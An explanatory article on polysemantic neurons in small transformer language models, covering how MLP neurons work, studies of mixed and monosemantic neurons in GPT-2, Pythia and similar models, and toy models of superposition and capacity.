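# Polysemantic neurons in small language models and the limits of explaining a layer neuron by neuron

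## What is a neuron in a language model, and what would it mean to explain one?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. The neurons are in the MLP layers. Each neuron produces one number, its activation, at every token.

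Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer such a network. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, which complicates the seemingly natural first step of describing them one at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small transformer at the AI company Anthropic that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they still disagree about how common they are and why they arise.

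We cannot avoid the problem by ignoring the MLP layers, because they hold two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). Studying the parameters without the activations is not enough either. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares the parameters to a compiled computer program and the activations to its variables, and a line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what its variables stand for. In transformers with only attention layers, we can multiply the matrices together until the intermediate variables disappear, but the nonlinear step in an MLP layer prevents this.

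### One token through a block

When a language model processes the token "New" in "She moved to New", it looks up a list of numbers for that token, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. In small models, this vector is typically a few hundred numbers long.

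In the first half of the block, the attention layer takes information from earlier tokens, perhaps that the sentence is about moving house, and adds it to the stream. The MLP layer then multiplies the stream by a matrix, which typically produces a vector four times as long, and adds a constant, the bias, to each coordinate. Next, it applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, and the results are the neurons' activations. Finally, it multiplies the activations by a second matrix, which produces a vector as long as the stream, and adds that vector and another bias to the stream.

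The simplest nonlinear function in use is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many models use GELU instead, which multiplies a number z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU is a smooth version of ReLU, but it dips slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs, so a GELU neuron can have a small negative activation.

After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities. Most transformers also rescale the stream each time a layer reads from it. The equations below leave out this step, called layer normalization.

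### The layer as a sum over neurons

Write x for the residual stream as the MLP layer receives it. Neuron i has an input vector rᵢ, which is one row of the first matrix, and a bias bᵢ. With φ for the nonlinear function, its activation is

aᵢ(x) = φ(rᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The neuron also has an output vector wᵢ, which is one column of the second matrix. The whole layer is then

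MLP(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) wᵢ + c

with c for the output bias. This sum holds exactly, whatever labels anyone gives the neurons. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the same sum and point out that the model therefore comes with a decomposition of its own, before anyone trains a second network to find one.

Training fixes the output vector wᵢ, and after that the text controls only how much of it the neuron adds. So there are two separate things to find out about a neuron. Its input side is when it fires, and its output side is the effect of adding wᵢ to the stream, above all which next tokens become more likely. Geva and colleagues call the two sides keys and values. In their experiments, the keys matched recognisable patterns in the training text, and the values, particularly in the upper layers, favoured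 tokens likely to come straight after those patterns.

In a model with a single block, much of what affects a neuron and what the neuron affects can be read directly from the weights. Elhage and colleagues show that the input to a neuron's nonlinear function is the sum of a contribution from the present token and one from each attention head (an attention layer has several heads working in parallel). Multiplying the first MLP matrix by the embedding matrix gives a table of how strongly each token in the vocabulary pushes each neuron up or down. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by the second MLP matrix gives a table of how strongly each neuron raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. This output table can be computed for the last MLP layer of any transformer. For earlier layers, it shows only part of a neuron's effect, because later layers also process what the neuron adds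 and may change their own outputs as a result.

Most work on what activates a neuron relies on text rather than the neuron's weights. Researchers run the model on a large corpus and collect the passages on which the neuron activates most strongly.

### A neuron with invented numbers

Suppose the residual stream has three coordinates and the vocabulary has three tokens. A ReLU neuron has input vector r = (2, −1, 1), bias b = −1 and output vector w = (0.5, 1, 0).

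At the token "New" the stream is x = (1, 0, 1). The dot product is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, the bias brings it down to 2, and ReLU leaves it alone, so the activation is 2. The neuron adds 2 × (0.5, 1, 0) = (1, 2, 0), and the stream becomes (2, 2, 1). The score of each next token is the dot product of the stream with that token's unembedding vector:

| Next token | Unembedding vector | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
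|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "York" | (0, 2, 1) | 1 | 5 | 11% | 94% |
| "the" | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 11% | 5% |
| full stop | (0, −1, 3) | 3 | 1 | 79% | 2% |

At the token "old" the stream is (0, 2, 1). The dot product is −1, the bias makes it −2, and ReLU turns that into zero, so the neuron adds nothing. So far the description "fires on 'New' and predicts 'York'" fits.

Now suppose the token is "GET", at the start of an HTTP request, and the stream is (2, 1, 0). The dot product is 4 − 1 + 0 = 3 and the activation is again 2. The neuron adds the same vector as before and raises the score of "York" by the same four points, though "York" makes no sense here. Other neurons have to cancel this increase unless the scores are already so far apart that four points hardly matter. Someone who knew only the first description would be wrong about this neuron on every web request in the corpus.

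### Why the neuron axes are a natural place to look

A vector of activations can be described coordinate by coordinate or along any other set of directions. For the residual stream, the choice is arbitrary as far as the architecture goes. If we rotate the stream in the same way at every position and adjust each matrix that writes to it or reads from it to match, the model computes the same function as before (layer normalization complicates this only slightly). The architecture therefore gives us no more reason to expect a meaning in the stream's seventeenth coordinate than in any other direction.

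The nonlinear function removes this freedom inside the MLP layer. For example, if two neurons have incoming values (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the rotation changes the result, the original axes matter to the computation, and researchers say that the neurons form a privileged basis. When a property of the text has its own neuron, the nonlinear function can act on it without affecting other properties, which is one reason to expect training to align properties with neurons. Elhage and colleagues, who make this argument, claim only that the privileged basis makes such alignment plausible.

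The claim about the residual stream needs a qualification, because trained streams do have some unusual coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of those coordinates reached extreme values. When they trained models with random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers, the extreme coordinates disappeared from the stream and the models performed as well as the original. They tentatively attribute the extreme values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the updates to each weight separately. If that is right, the extreme values are a by-product of training that the model can do without, and they give little reason to interpret the stream one coordinate at a time.

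### Features, and neurons with one or several of them

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in Korean". Researchers look for features that they can understand separately, because the amount they must understand then grows only in proportion to the number of features. Studying a space of activations region by region is impractical because the number of distinct regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one describable feature and polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated ones. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

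The definition says "apparently" because a neuron that looks incoherent may respond to a single property that nobody has yet thought of. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire note that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one treats as a single concept. Their colleague Cammarata adds in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it also depends on how far down the neuron's activation spectrum one looks, from its maximum to barely active. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weak activations include other voyages and other steam-age technology, which could be counted as one feature or three. A count of polysemantic neurons means little unless one knows how the person counting treats such cases.

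Whether a neuron appears polysemantic can also depend on whether one examines its inputs or its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much larger model from Meta, that helps recall two unrelated facts, the name of the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix software with scripture, but in both cases it contributes the token "John". An automatically written description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

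### What a complete account would have to deliver

A neuron-by-neuron decomposition of a layer describes what each neuron responds to and what it does. In one sense, the equations above already provide this. For example, neuron 300 fires when r₃₀₀ · x + b₃₀₀ is positive. That statement is exact, but it doesn't help a reader understand the neuron. Explaining the neurons means replacing such statements with short descriptions in ordinary terms while losing as little accuracy as possible.

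Bricken and colleagues set out conditions that a decomposition of an MLP layer should meet. They were writing about learned features, but the same conditions apply to neurons. A description of what activates a neuron has to hold on varied text, including unusual text written to test it, and for a complete account it has to cover weak activations as well as strong ones. A description of the neuron's effects has to specify what changes in the model when the neuron fires more or less strongly, and it should be consistent with the description of what activates it. If a neuron supposedly detects Korean text but raises the scores of English legal terms, it needs a better explanation. The features together also have to explain a significant portion of what the layer does, as measured by the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

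That last condition is the hardest for a list of neurons to meet, because it concerns the list as a whole. A researcher can explain fifty neurons very well and still not know what the layer does, if the other few thousand produce most of its output. With a complete list, someone could take any prediction the model makes and say in words what each active neuron contributed and why.

### The models small enough to inspect

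Most of the evidence comes from models with few enough neurons that going through all of them is at least conceivable.

| Model | MLP layers | Stream width | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 1 | 128 | 512 | 512 |
| TinyStories-33M | 4 | 768 | 3,072 | 12,288 |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 | 2,048 | 12,288 |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |

Bricken and colleagues trained the one-layer transformer on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. It uses ReLU, and they trained two copies from different random starting points to compare them. They call this kind of model "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft trained the TinyStories models in 2023 on synthetic children's stories with a very limited vocabulary. The largest has about 33 million parameters, and others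 in the family have one to eight layers. Pythia-70M is among the smallest in a series of models that the non-profit EleutherAI trained on the Pile and released for research. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is the largest of the four, with about 124 million parameters. A full account of it would need nearly 74,000 descriptions, one for each side of each neuron.

All four models have the simple neurons described above, with one input vector each, but many newer and larger models do not. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) explain in *GLUScope* that neurons in models such as Llama have two input vectors, one of which acts as a gate: the model passes one dot product through the nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other. Each dot product can be positive or negative, so there are four combinations of signs, and each may go with a different kind of text. In a model with 7 billion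 parameters, they examined a neuron whose output vector points towards the word "again". For three of the four combinations, they found no clear link between that word and the text that made the neuron fire. The link appeared only when both dot products were negative, about 17% of the time, often on the word "once", where "again" was a likely next word.

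## What do individual neurons respond to?

### Mixtures in the one-layer model

The one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied has several mixed neurons, including the one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Some of the others respond to mixtures that are easier to summarise. Neuron 489 fires on a range of languages other than English. Neuron 470 fires on base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits), but also on program code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

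Bricken and colleagues trained a second network to find features in the layer, and one of the features it found was Arabic script. They came across these neurons while checking whether any single neuron already responded to Arabic script in the same way. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its twenty strongest examples, and only one of those examples was in Arabic, while eighteen were in English. Neuron 489's activations best matched the Arabic feature, but Arabic made up only a small fraction of the text that activated it. Neuron 489 was also the closest match for Hebrew, with a correlation of only 0.1. DNA sequences made up a small fraction of the text that activated neuron 67. Someone who described every neuron from its strongest examples would probably never learn that the model represents Arabic script.

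The label "not in English" fits neuron 489's inputs better than its outputs. The neuron could be called monosemantic because "not in English" is a single property. Arabic is also only 0.13% of tokens in the training text, so it would make up a small share of the activations of any neuron that fired equally on all foreign languages. But neuron 489 promotes many Russian and Korean tokens, while its effect on Arabic tokens is close to zero and sometimes negative. On an Arabic text, the label would correctly predict that the neuron can fire but would be a poor guide to its effect on the output.

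### Why some contexts can share a neuron

Bricken and colleagues point out that languages are natural candidates for sharing a neuron, because a text is almost always in one language at a time. As an invented example, suppose a layer has four neurons and the text can be in any of six languages. Four neurons form six pairs, so each language can activate its own pair. Every neuron then fires for three languages and looks polysemantic, but a later layer can still identify the language by adding up the activations of each pair. If active neurons have an activation of 1 and inactive neurons 0, the right pair gives 2 and every other pair gives 1 or 0.

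The scheme fails if two languages can be present at the same token. When the language represented by neurons 1 and 2 appears with the one represented by neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons fire. The same four would fire if the language represented by neurons 1 and 3 appeared with the one represented by neurons 2 and 4, so later layers could not distinguish the two cases.

The same reasoning applies to citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A token rarely belongs to two of these, so the model loses little by having one neuron respond to all four. This doesn't explain why these particular four share a neuron.

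### Neurons with one clear role

Other neurons are much easier to describe. Neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, makes the token " an" more likely. Researchers found it by comparing a prompt about an apple, where " an" was the likely next token, with the same prompt about a lemon, where " a" was. When they ran the model on the lemon prompt but gave this neuron its activation from the apple prompt, they recovered half of the difference between the two prompts in how strongly the model favoured " an" over " a". Replacing the whole layer's activations in the same way recovered 49%, so the layer's other neurons added nothing useful here.

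The researchers then ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The more strongly the neuron fired, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The neuron's output vector also promotes "An" and other variants of the word. A similar neuron was less specific, promoting both "though" and "however", which have related meanings.

Finding one monosemantic neuron is little evidence of how common they are. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that reappear when the same model is trained again from different random starting weights, because they expected these to be more likely to be monosemantic. They ran five copies of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium on 100 million tokens and measured the correlation between every neuron in one copy and every neuron in the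 others of the same size. Among so many neurons, some will match by chance, so they repeated the measurement after randomly mixing together the neurons in each layer of the other copies. They called a neuron universal if its highest correlation with a neuron in another copy, averaged over the other four copies, exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5.

In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (a little over 1%) met the test for universality. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and higher in GPT-2 Small, at 4.16%. Most of the universal neurons had clear interpretations. The researchers sorted many of them into families and found some recurring roles by studying the neurons' weights.

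| Family | What the neurons do |
|---|---|
| Unigram | Fire on one particular word or part of a word, mostly in the first two layers |
| Previous-token | Fire according to the token before, for example if it contained a comma |
| Position | Fire according to how far the token is from the start of the text |
| Syntax | Fire on grammatical properties such as negation, plurals or verb forms |
| Semantic | Fire on a topic or context, such as medical abstracts or places in Canada |
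| Prediction | Raise the scores of a related set of next tokens, such as years |
| Suppression | Lower the scores of such a set, mostly in the last layers |
| Entropy | Make the model more or less certain while barely changing the order of its predictions |
| Attention deactivation | Reduce the output of an attention head in a later layer |

For 18 of the 26 letters, Gurnee and colleagues found a universal unigram neuron that fires most strongly on the letter by itself and more weakly on tokens that begin with it. Suppression neurons are harder to interpret. One that lowers the scores of years fires more often when the next token is a year, so a description based only on when it fires would wrongly suggest that it promotes years. The team proposes that it fires when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that it moderates the effect of the neurons that promote years.

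The figure of 1 to 5% measures how many neurons are universal, not how many are monosemantic. One copy of a model may have a clean neuron for a feature that another copy represents with several neurons, and two copies may both mix the same features in one neuron. The figure also depends heavily on the threshold for calling a neuron universal. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five copies of GPT-2 Small three quarters of the way through training. They counted 5.71% of neurons as universal with a threshold of 0.5, 11.33% with 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6. Universal neurons also appeared early, with the share already at 4.74% a quarter of the way through training. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

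Their most striking result comes from ablating neurons, or setting their outputs to zero. Ablating all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the others, some 94% of the total, changed them very little. Much of the change came from the universal neurons in the first layer. If this result holds up, most of GPT-2 Small's neurons together contribute surprisingly little, but it would need replication before anyone used it to justify ignoring them. *Darkness Visible* (2026) also describes 27 neurons in GPT-2 Small's final MLP layer that can be read as a program that determines whether the layer should intervene in a prediction. About 3,040 others in that layer adjust the prediction to its context and remain opaque.

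### Phrases spread over several neurons

One can also start from a feature and ask which neurons carry it, rather than start from a neuron and ask what it responds to. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) does this with sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. To probe for French, researchers label texts as French or not, record the neurons' activations, and fit a weight for each neuron so that the weighted sum is high for French and low for everything else. A probe that uses thousands of neurons may succeed without showing where the information is, so a k-sparse probe is limited to at most k neurons. If it works well with k = 1, a single neuron is nearly enough to recognise French. If it works badly with one neuron but well with three, the information is probably spread across several neurons.

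Choosing the neurons is difficult because a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 1.4 billion groups of three, too many to try one by one. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the feature. They then refitted the probe repeatedly, dropping the neurons with the smallest weights each time. For small sets of neurons, they also used an algorithm that can find a provably optimal choice. They probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

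The features included 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", which mean something different from their separate words. In the early layers, many single neurons distinguished one of these phrases almost perfectly from phrases that shared only one of its words. But in a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. For example, one neuron in the second layer of Pythia-70M fires on "prime factors" and much else. In 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a researcher who saw only those examples would have missed nearly everything else it responds to.

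The team found three neurons in a single layer that all fire on "social security" and mostly ignore phrases with only one of the two words. Each also fires on other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the set of other phrases is different for each neuron. When the researchers added up the three activations, the sum separated "social security" almost completely from everything else. This is the four-neuron scheme in a real model, and it suits phrases well because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token.

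### Contexts with a neuron of their own

In the middle layers, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to one context each, such as French text, patent documents or code in the programming language Go. One neuron in Pythia-1B fires on the word "return" only in Go, although many programming languages use it. Ablating one of these neurons made the model worse at predicting text in that neuron's context but hardly affected its predictions of other text. In Pythia-70M, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8%. The equivalent increase in the model with 6.9 billion parameters was 0.2%.

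A dedicated French neuron is somewhat at odds with neuron 489 in the one-layer model, which mixes languages. The team suggests that a context can be important enough to justify its own neuron because it affects nearly every token in a text. The one-layer model also has far fewer neurons than Pythia-70M, so it may have had fewer available to dedicate to a single language.

Proving that a neuron responds to only one thing is very hard, as the team acknowledges. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, which may or may not count as an exception. A neuron could also respond to a second feature so rare that no random sample of text would reveal it. Probing can also give a neuron the wrong label. One neuron scored over 0.95 out of 1 as a detector of scientific paper titles, but titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which the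 probing data had barely included. A probe that needs several neurons doesn't prove that those neurons are polysemantic, because the model might represent "athlete" with a separate monosemantic neuron for each sport.

The contrast between early and middle layers also has exceptions. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) found hundreds of neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that respond to the general character of the surrounding text. Six of that layer's attention heads attend widely to the preceding tokens, so their combined output is roughly a weighted average of those tokens. Using the model's weights and measurements from one sample text, Gibson could calculate how much each token in the vocabulary raises or lowers a neuron's activation when it occurs earlier in the text. "BBC", "favour" and "centre" raise the activation of neuron 704, while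 "color", "Texas" and "baseball" lower it, so the neuron separates Commonwealth from American English. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religious texts or code.

The median correlation between the calculated and actual contributions was about 0.95. But Gibson measured only what these six heads contribute when the current token is "the", so the neurons may also respond to other things. Neurons in Pythia's first MLP layer cannot use earlier tokens in this way, because attention and the MLP run in parallel in each Pythia block, so the first layer's neurons receive only the current token.

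### Dead neurons, token detectors and positional neurons

Some neurons appear to respond to nothing. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so a neuron is either active or exactly zero. Many neurons in the first half of the network were dead, meaning they never became active on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons were dead. A few of them may respond to inputs too rare to appear in that text. Smaller models had fewer dead neurons, and the 350-million-parameter model, which applies layer normalization at a different point from the others, had none.

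The same early layers contain neurons that detect n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. The simplest detect single tokens. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if it fired at least 95% of the time when one of up to five tokens was present, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". These neurons respond consistently to particular spellings, but a word with several meanings activates them in every sense. They are rare. The largest model has 5,351 among more than two million neurons, and smaller models have fewer.

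The "school" neuron promotes plausible next tokens such as "district", but unexpectedly, it also lowers the score of "school" itself. More than 80% of the token detectors likewise lower the score of the token that activates them. This helps remove the current token from the residual stream and make room for the prediction of the next one.

Other neurons respond to a token's position, regardless of the text. The team found them by measuring how much information a token's position gives about whether a neuron is active. Ten such neurons in the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model each switch on and off over regular stretches of positions. Their patterns are shifted so that together they cover every position, and all ten are needed to do so. The largest models have no neurons with this regular pattern. A researcher who looked for a theme in the passages that activate a positional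 neuron would not find one, and might wrongly conclude that the neuron is polysemantic.

### One neuron and 475 features

In *How polysemantic can one neuron be?*, Anders (2024) studied how many features can involve the same neuron in a two-layer TinyStories model with 33 million parameters. Anders used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. This list had 32,768 directions, or learned features, and Anders recorded which neuron had the largest component in each. Neuron 703 had the largest component in 475 features, while many neurons had the largest in only a handful. Some of the 475 fired on "Once upon a time", some on exciting moments likely to end in an exclamation mark, and others on verbs or everyday objects.

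This shows that learned features can be very unevenly distributed over neurons, but not that neuron 703 responds to 475 different things. A direction's largest component may still be a small part of it, and the features Anders found easiest to label had little of their direction along neuron 703. Features closer to the neuron were harder to interpret. The largest component can also be negative, so the neuron may not fire when the feature is present. In the one-layer model, the three largest components of the Arabic feature were all negative.

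The count also depends on the autoencoder. A longer list of directions might split one feature into several and raise the count. The list was also an imperfect substitute for the layer. Replacing the layer with it raised the model's loss by about 25%, compared with 115% for removing the layer.

### Mixing under controlled conditions

Nobody knows the true list of features in an ordinary language model, which is a problem for all these studies. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tried to avoid this problem by training a five-layer TinyStories model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at any token. These neurons were much easier to describe than those of an ordinary model. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used it to judge which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Its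 judgments were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 60% of the time for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The team then trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which had eight times as many. Each sparse neuron was represented mostly by about 20 ordinary neurons, and each ordinary neuron helped represent about 150 sparse ones. In one ordinary neuron, the four strongest contributions came from sparse neurons that predict body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". These predictions are largely unrelated, and because each follows a different word, they never compete at the same token. The ordinary layer learned only to copy another layer's output, so the figure of 150 may not apply to models that learn directly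 from text. Even so, Korznikov and colleagues could identify which sparse neurons were combined in each ordinary neuron, which is impossible for neuron 489 or neuron 703.

Mixed neurons are easy to find in recent small models too. *DUNE* (2026) describes three in Google's Gemma 3 270M. One responds to both web styling and conversational prose, another to chemistry, biology and software, and a third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that in Llama, a larger model, different concepts tend to occupy different parts of a neuron's activation range, with limited overlap. If that held generally, the strength of an activation would help to show which concept was present. Strength is less informative for the "social security" neurons in Pythia, because unrelated phrases can activate them just as strongly or more so.

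Automated tests can also easily miss that a neuron responds to a mixture of inputs. Tests of single descriptions gave the three Gemma neurons scores of 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93 out of 1, with the highest score going to the neuron that fires on both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

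## How can a layer represent more features than it has neurons?

In the earlier example, four on/off neurons represented six languages because each language switched on a different pair. This code suits languages because a text is almost always in one language at a time. Suppose instead that the six features are independent, so several can be active at once. Call the neurons A, B, C and D, and name each feature after its pair: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. A later layer treats a feature as present when both its neurons are on.

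The later layer still reads a feature correctly when it is the only one active. If AB and AC are active together, A, B and C are on, and the later layer wrongly reads BC as present too. AB and CD together switch on all four neurons, which produces four false readings. Any two features active together cause at least one false reading. Such errors, where other active features disturb the reading of a feature, are called interference.

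The damage from the pair code depends on how often features are active at the same time. The obvious alternative gives four features a neuron each and drops the other two, so it makes one error whenever a dropped feature is active.

| Each feature is active on | Two or more features coincide on | Errors per 100 inputs, pair code | Errors per 100 inputs, two features dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 0.15% of inputs | 0.24 | 2 |
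| 20% of inputs | 34% of inputs | 62 | 40 |

Sharing neurons among features and dropping the features that don't fit produce equal error when each feature is active on about 10% of inputs. Below that, sharing is better, because a dropped feature causes an error every time it appears, while sharing causes errors only when features are active together. The superposition account therefore depends on features being sparse, meaning rarely active.

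Geometrically, AB is the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) in the space of activations, and AC is (1, 0, 1, 0), which overlaps with it. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with n. Small overlaps between pairs of directions don't guarantee correct readings. For example, AB and CD don't overlap at all, but they have the same sum as AC and BD.

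### Networks that learn to share dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether training produces such codes without anyone designing them. They built artificial data with known features that are sparse, more numerous than the model's hidden dimensions and unequal in importance. They argue that the features of language share these three properties. For example, most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King, and people with a modest public presence probably come up less than once in a million tokens, though language models can describe some of them.

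Their basic network starts with a vector f of features. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies f by a matrix W to produce a shorter vector

h = Wf

and then tries to reconstruct the features from it:

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written dᵢ here, is the direction that represents feature i. Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, so the network estimates feature i by taking the dot product of h with dᵢ, adding a learned bias and applying ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of

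L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (fᵢ − fᵢ′)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i costs.

With five features and two dimensions, what the network learns depends on how sparse the features are. When the features are always active, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and leaves out the rest. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, it represents four of them as two pairs of exactly opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five in a pentagon.

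The ReLU in the readout makes this possible. Suppose only feature i is active, with a value of 1. The error it causes in another feature j is

Iⱼ · ReLU(dᵢ · dⱼ + bⱼ)²

If the two directions point away from each other, their dot product is negative and ReLU removes the error. A slightly negative bias also removes the error from small positive overlaps, but it makes the readings of active features a little too low. Without the ReLU, overlaps of either sign cause errors. When Elhage and colleagues removed it, the network represented only as many features as it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

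The changes between solutions are often abrupt. If two features compete for a single dimension, the network can keep either one or store them in opposite directions, and a small change in sparsity or importance can switch it between these options. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average feature took up almost exactly half a dimension over a wide range of sparsity, because the features formed opposite pairs. Other features formed triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspect this tidy geometry is at least partly specific to their toy model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports a simpler pattern in toy networks with 1,000 features of unequal frequency. The more frequent features were better represented, and the directions of most features had lengths close to either one or zero.

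Whether features share a dimension depends on whether they occur together. Features that never appeared in the same input tended to point in opposite directions, and features that always appeared together were at right angles when there were enough dimensions. This is consistent with neurons in real language models that respond to both web requests and Korean text, which rarely appear together.

The model has no neurons so far, because no nonlinear function is applied to h and we could rotate h without changing the output. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a second ReLU, so that h = ReLU(Wf), and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. They trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity and examined the one with the lowest loss. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented a single feature. Between about 20% and 50%, the three most important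 features kept their own neurons, while three others shared the remaining two. At 4% or less, all ten features were represented, each by a different pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so this is the same code as the one at the start of this section.

The team points out a weakness in this result. The network only has to reproduce its input, so the ReLU on its neurons hinders it, whereas in a real MLP layer the nonlinear function is the reason for having the layer. When the neurons had biases, training made the biases positive, which kept the neurons in the range where ReLU leaves its input unchanged.

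### Which features get a dimension of their own

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat dimensions as a limited resource that training distributes among features. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (dᵢ · dᵢ)² / Σⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. Capacity is 1 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and it falls as they overlap with it. A feature without a direction has capacity 0. The capacities of all the features can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

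In the pair code, the dot product of AB with itself is 2, and its square is 4. AB has a dot product of 1 with each of the four features that share one of its neurons, and 0 with CD. Its capacity is therefore 4 / (4 + 4), or one half. The six features together use only 3 of the 4 dimensions. Directions with some negative entries could use all four dimensions and give each feature a capacity of two thirds.

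Suppose giving a feature more capacity always lowers the loss. At the best allocation, a little extra capacity would then lower the loss equally for every feature that has only part of a dimension, because otherwise moving capacity between these features would lower the loss further. The effect doesn't have to be equal for features so important that extra capacity would still lower the loss more for them than for the others even when they have a whole dimension, or for features too unimportant to get any capacity.

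Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σᵢ vᵢfᵢ², with fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares its input, which makes the mathematics manageable. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their sparsity enters through the kurtosis k, the average of a feature's fourth power, which is high for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. The best capacity is

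Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3)

when k is above 3, with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The number λ is the same for all features, and its value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. A feature gets its own dimension if its importance vᵢ is at least λ. The network ignores it if vᵢ is below 2λ/(k − 1), and features in between share.

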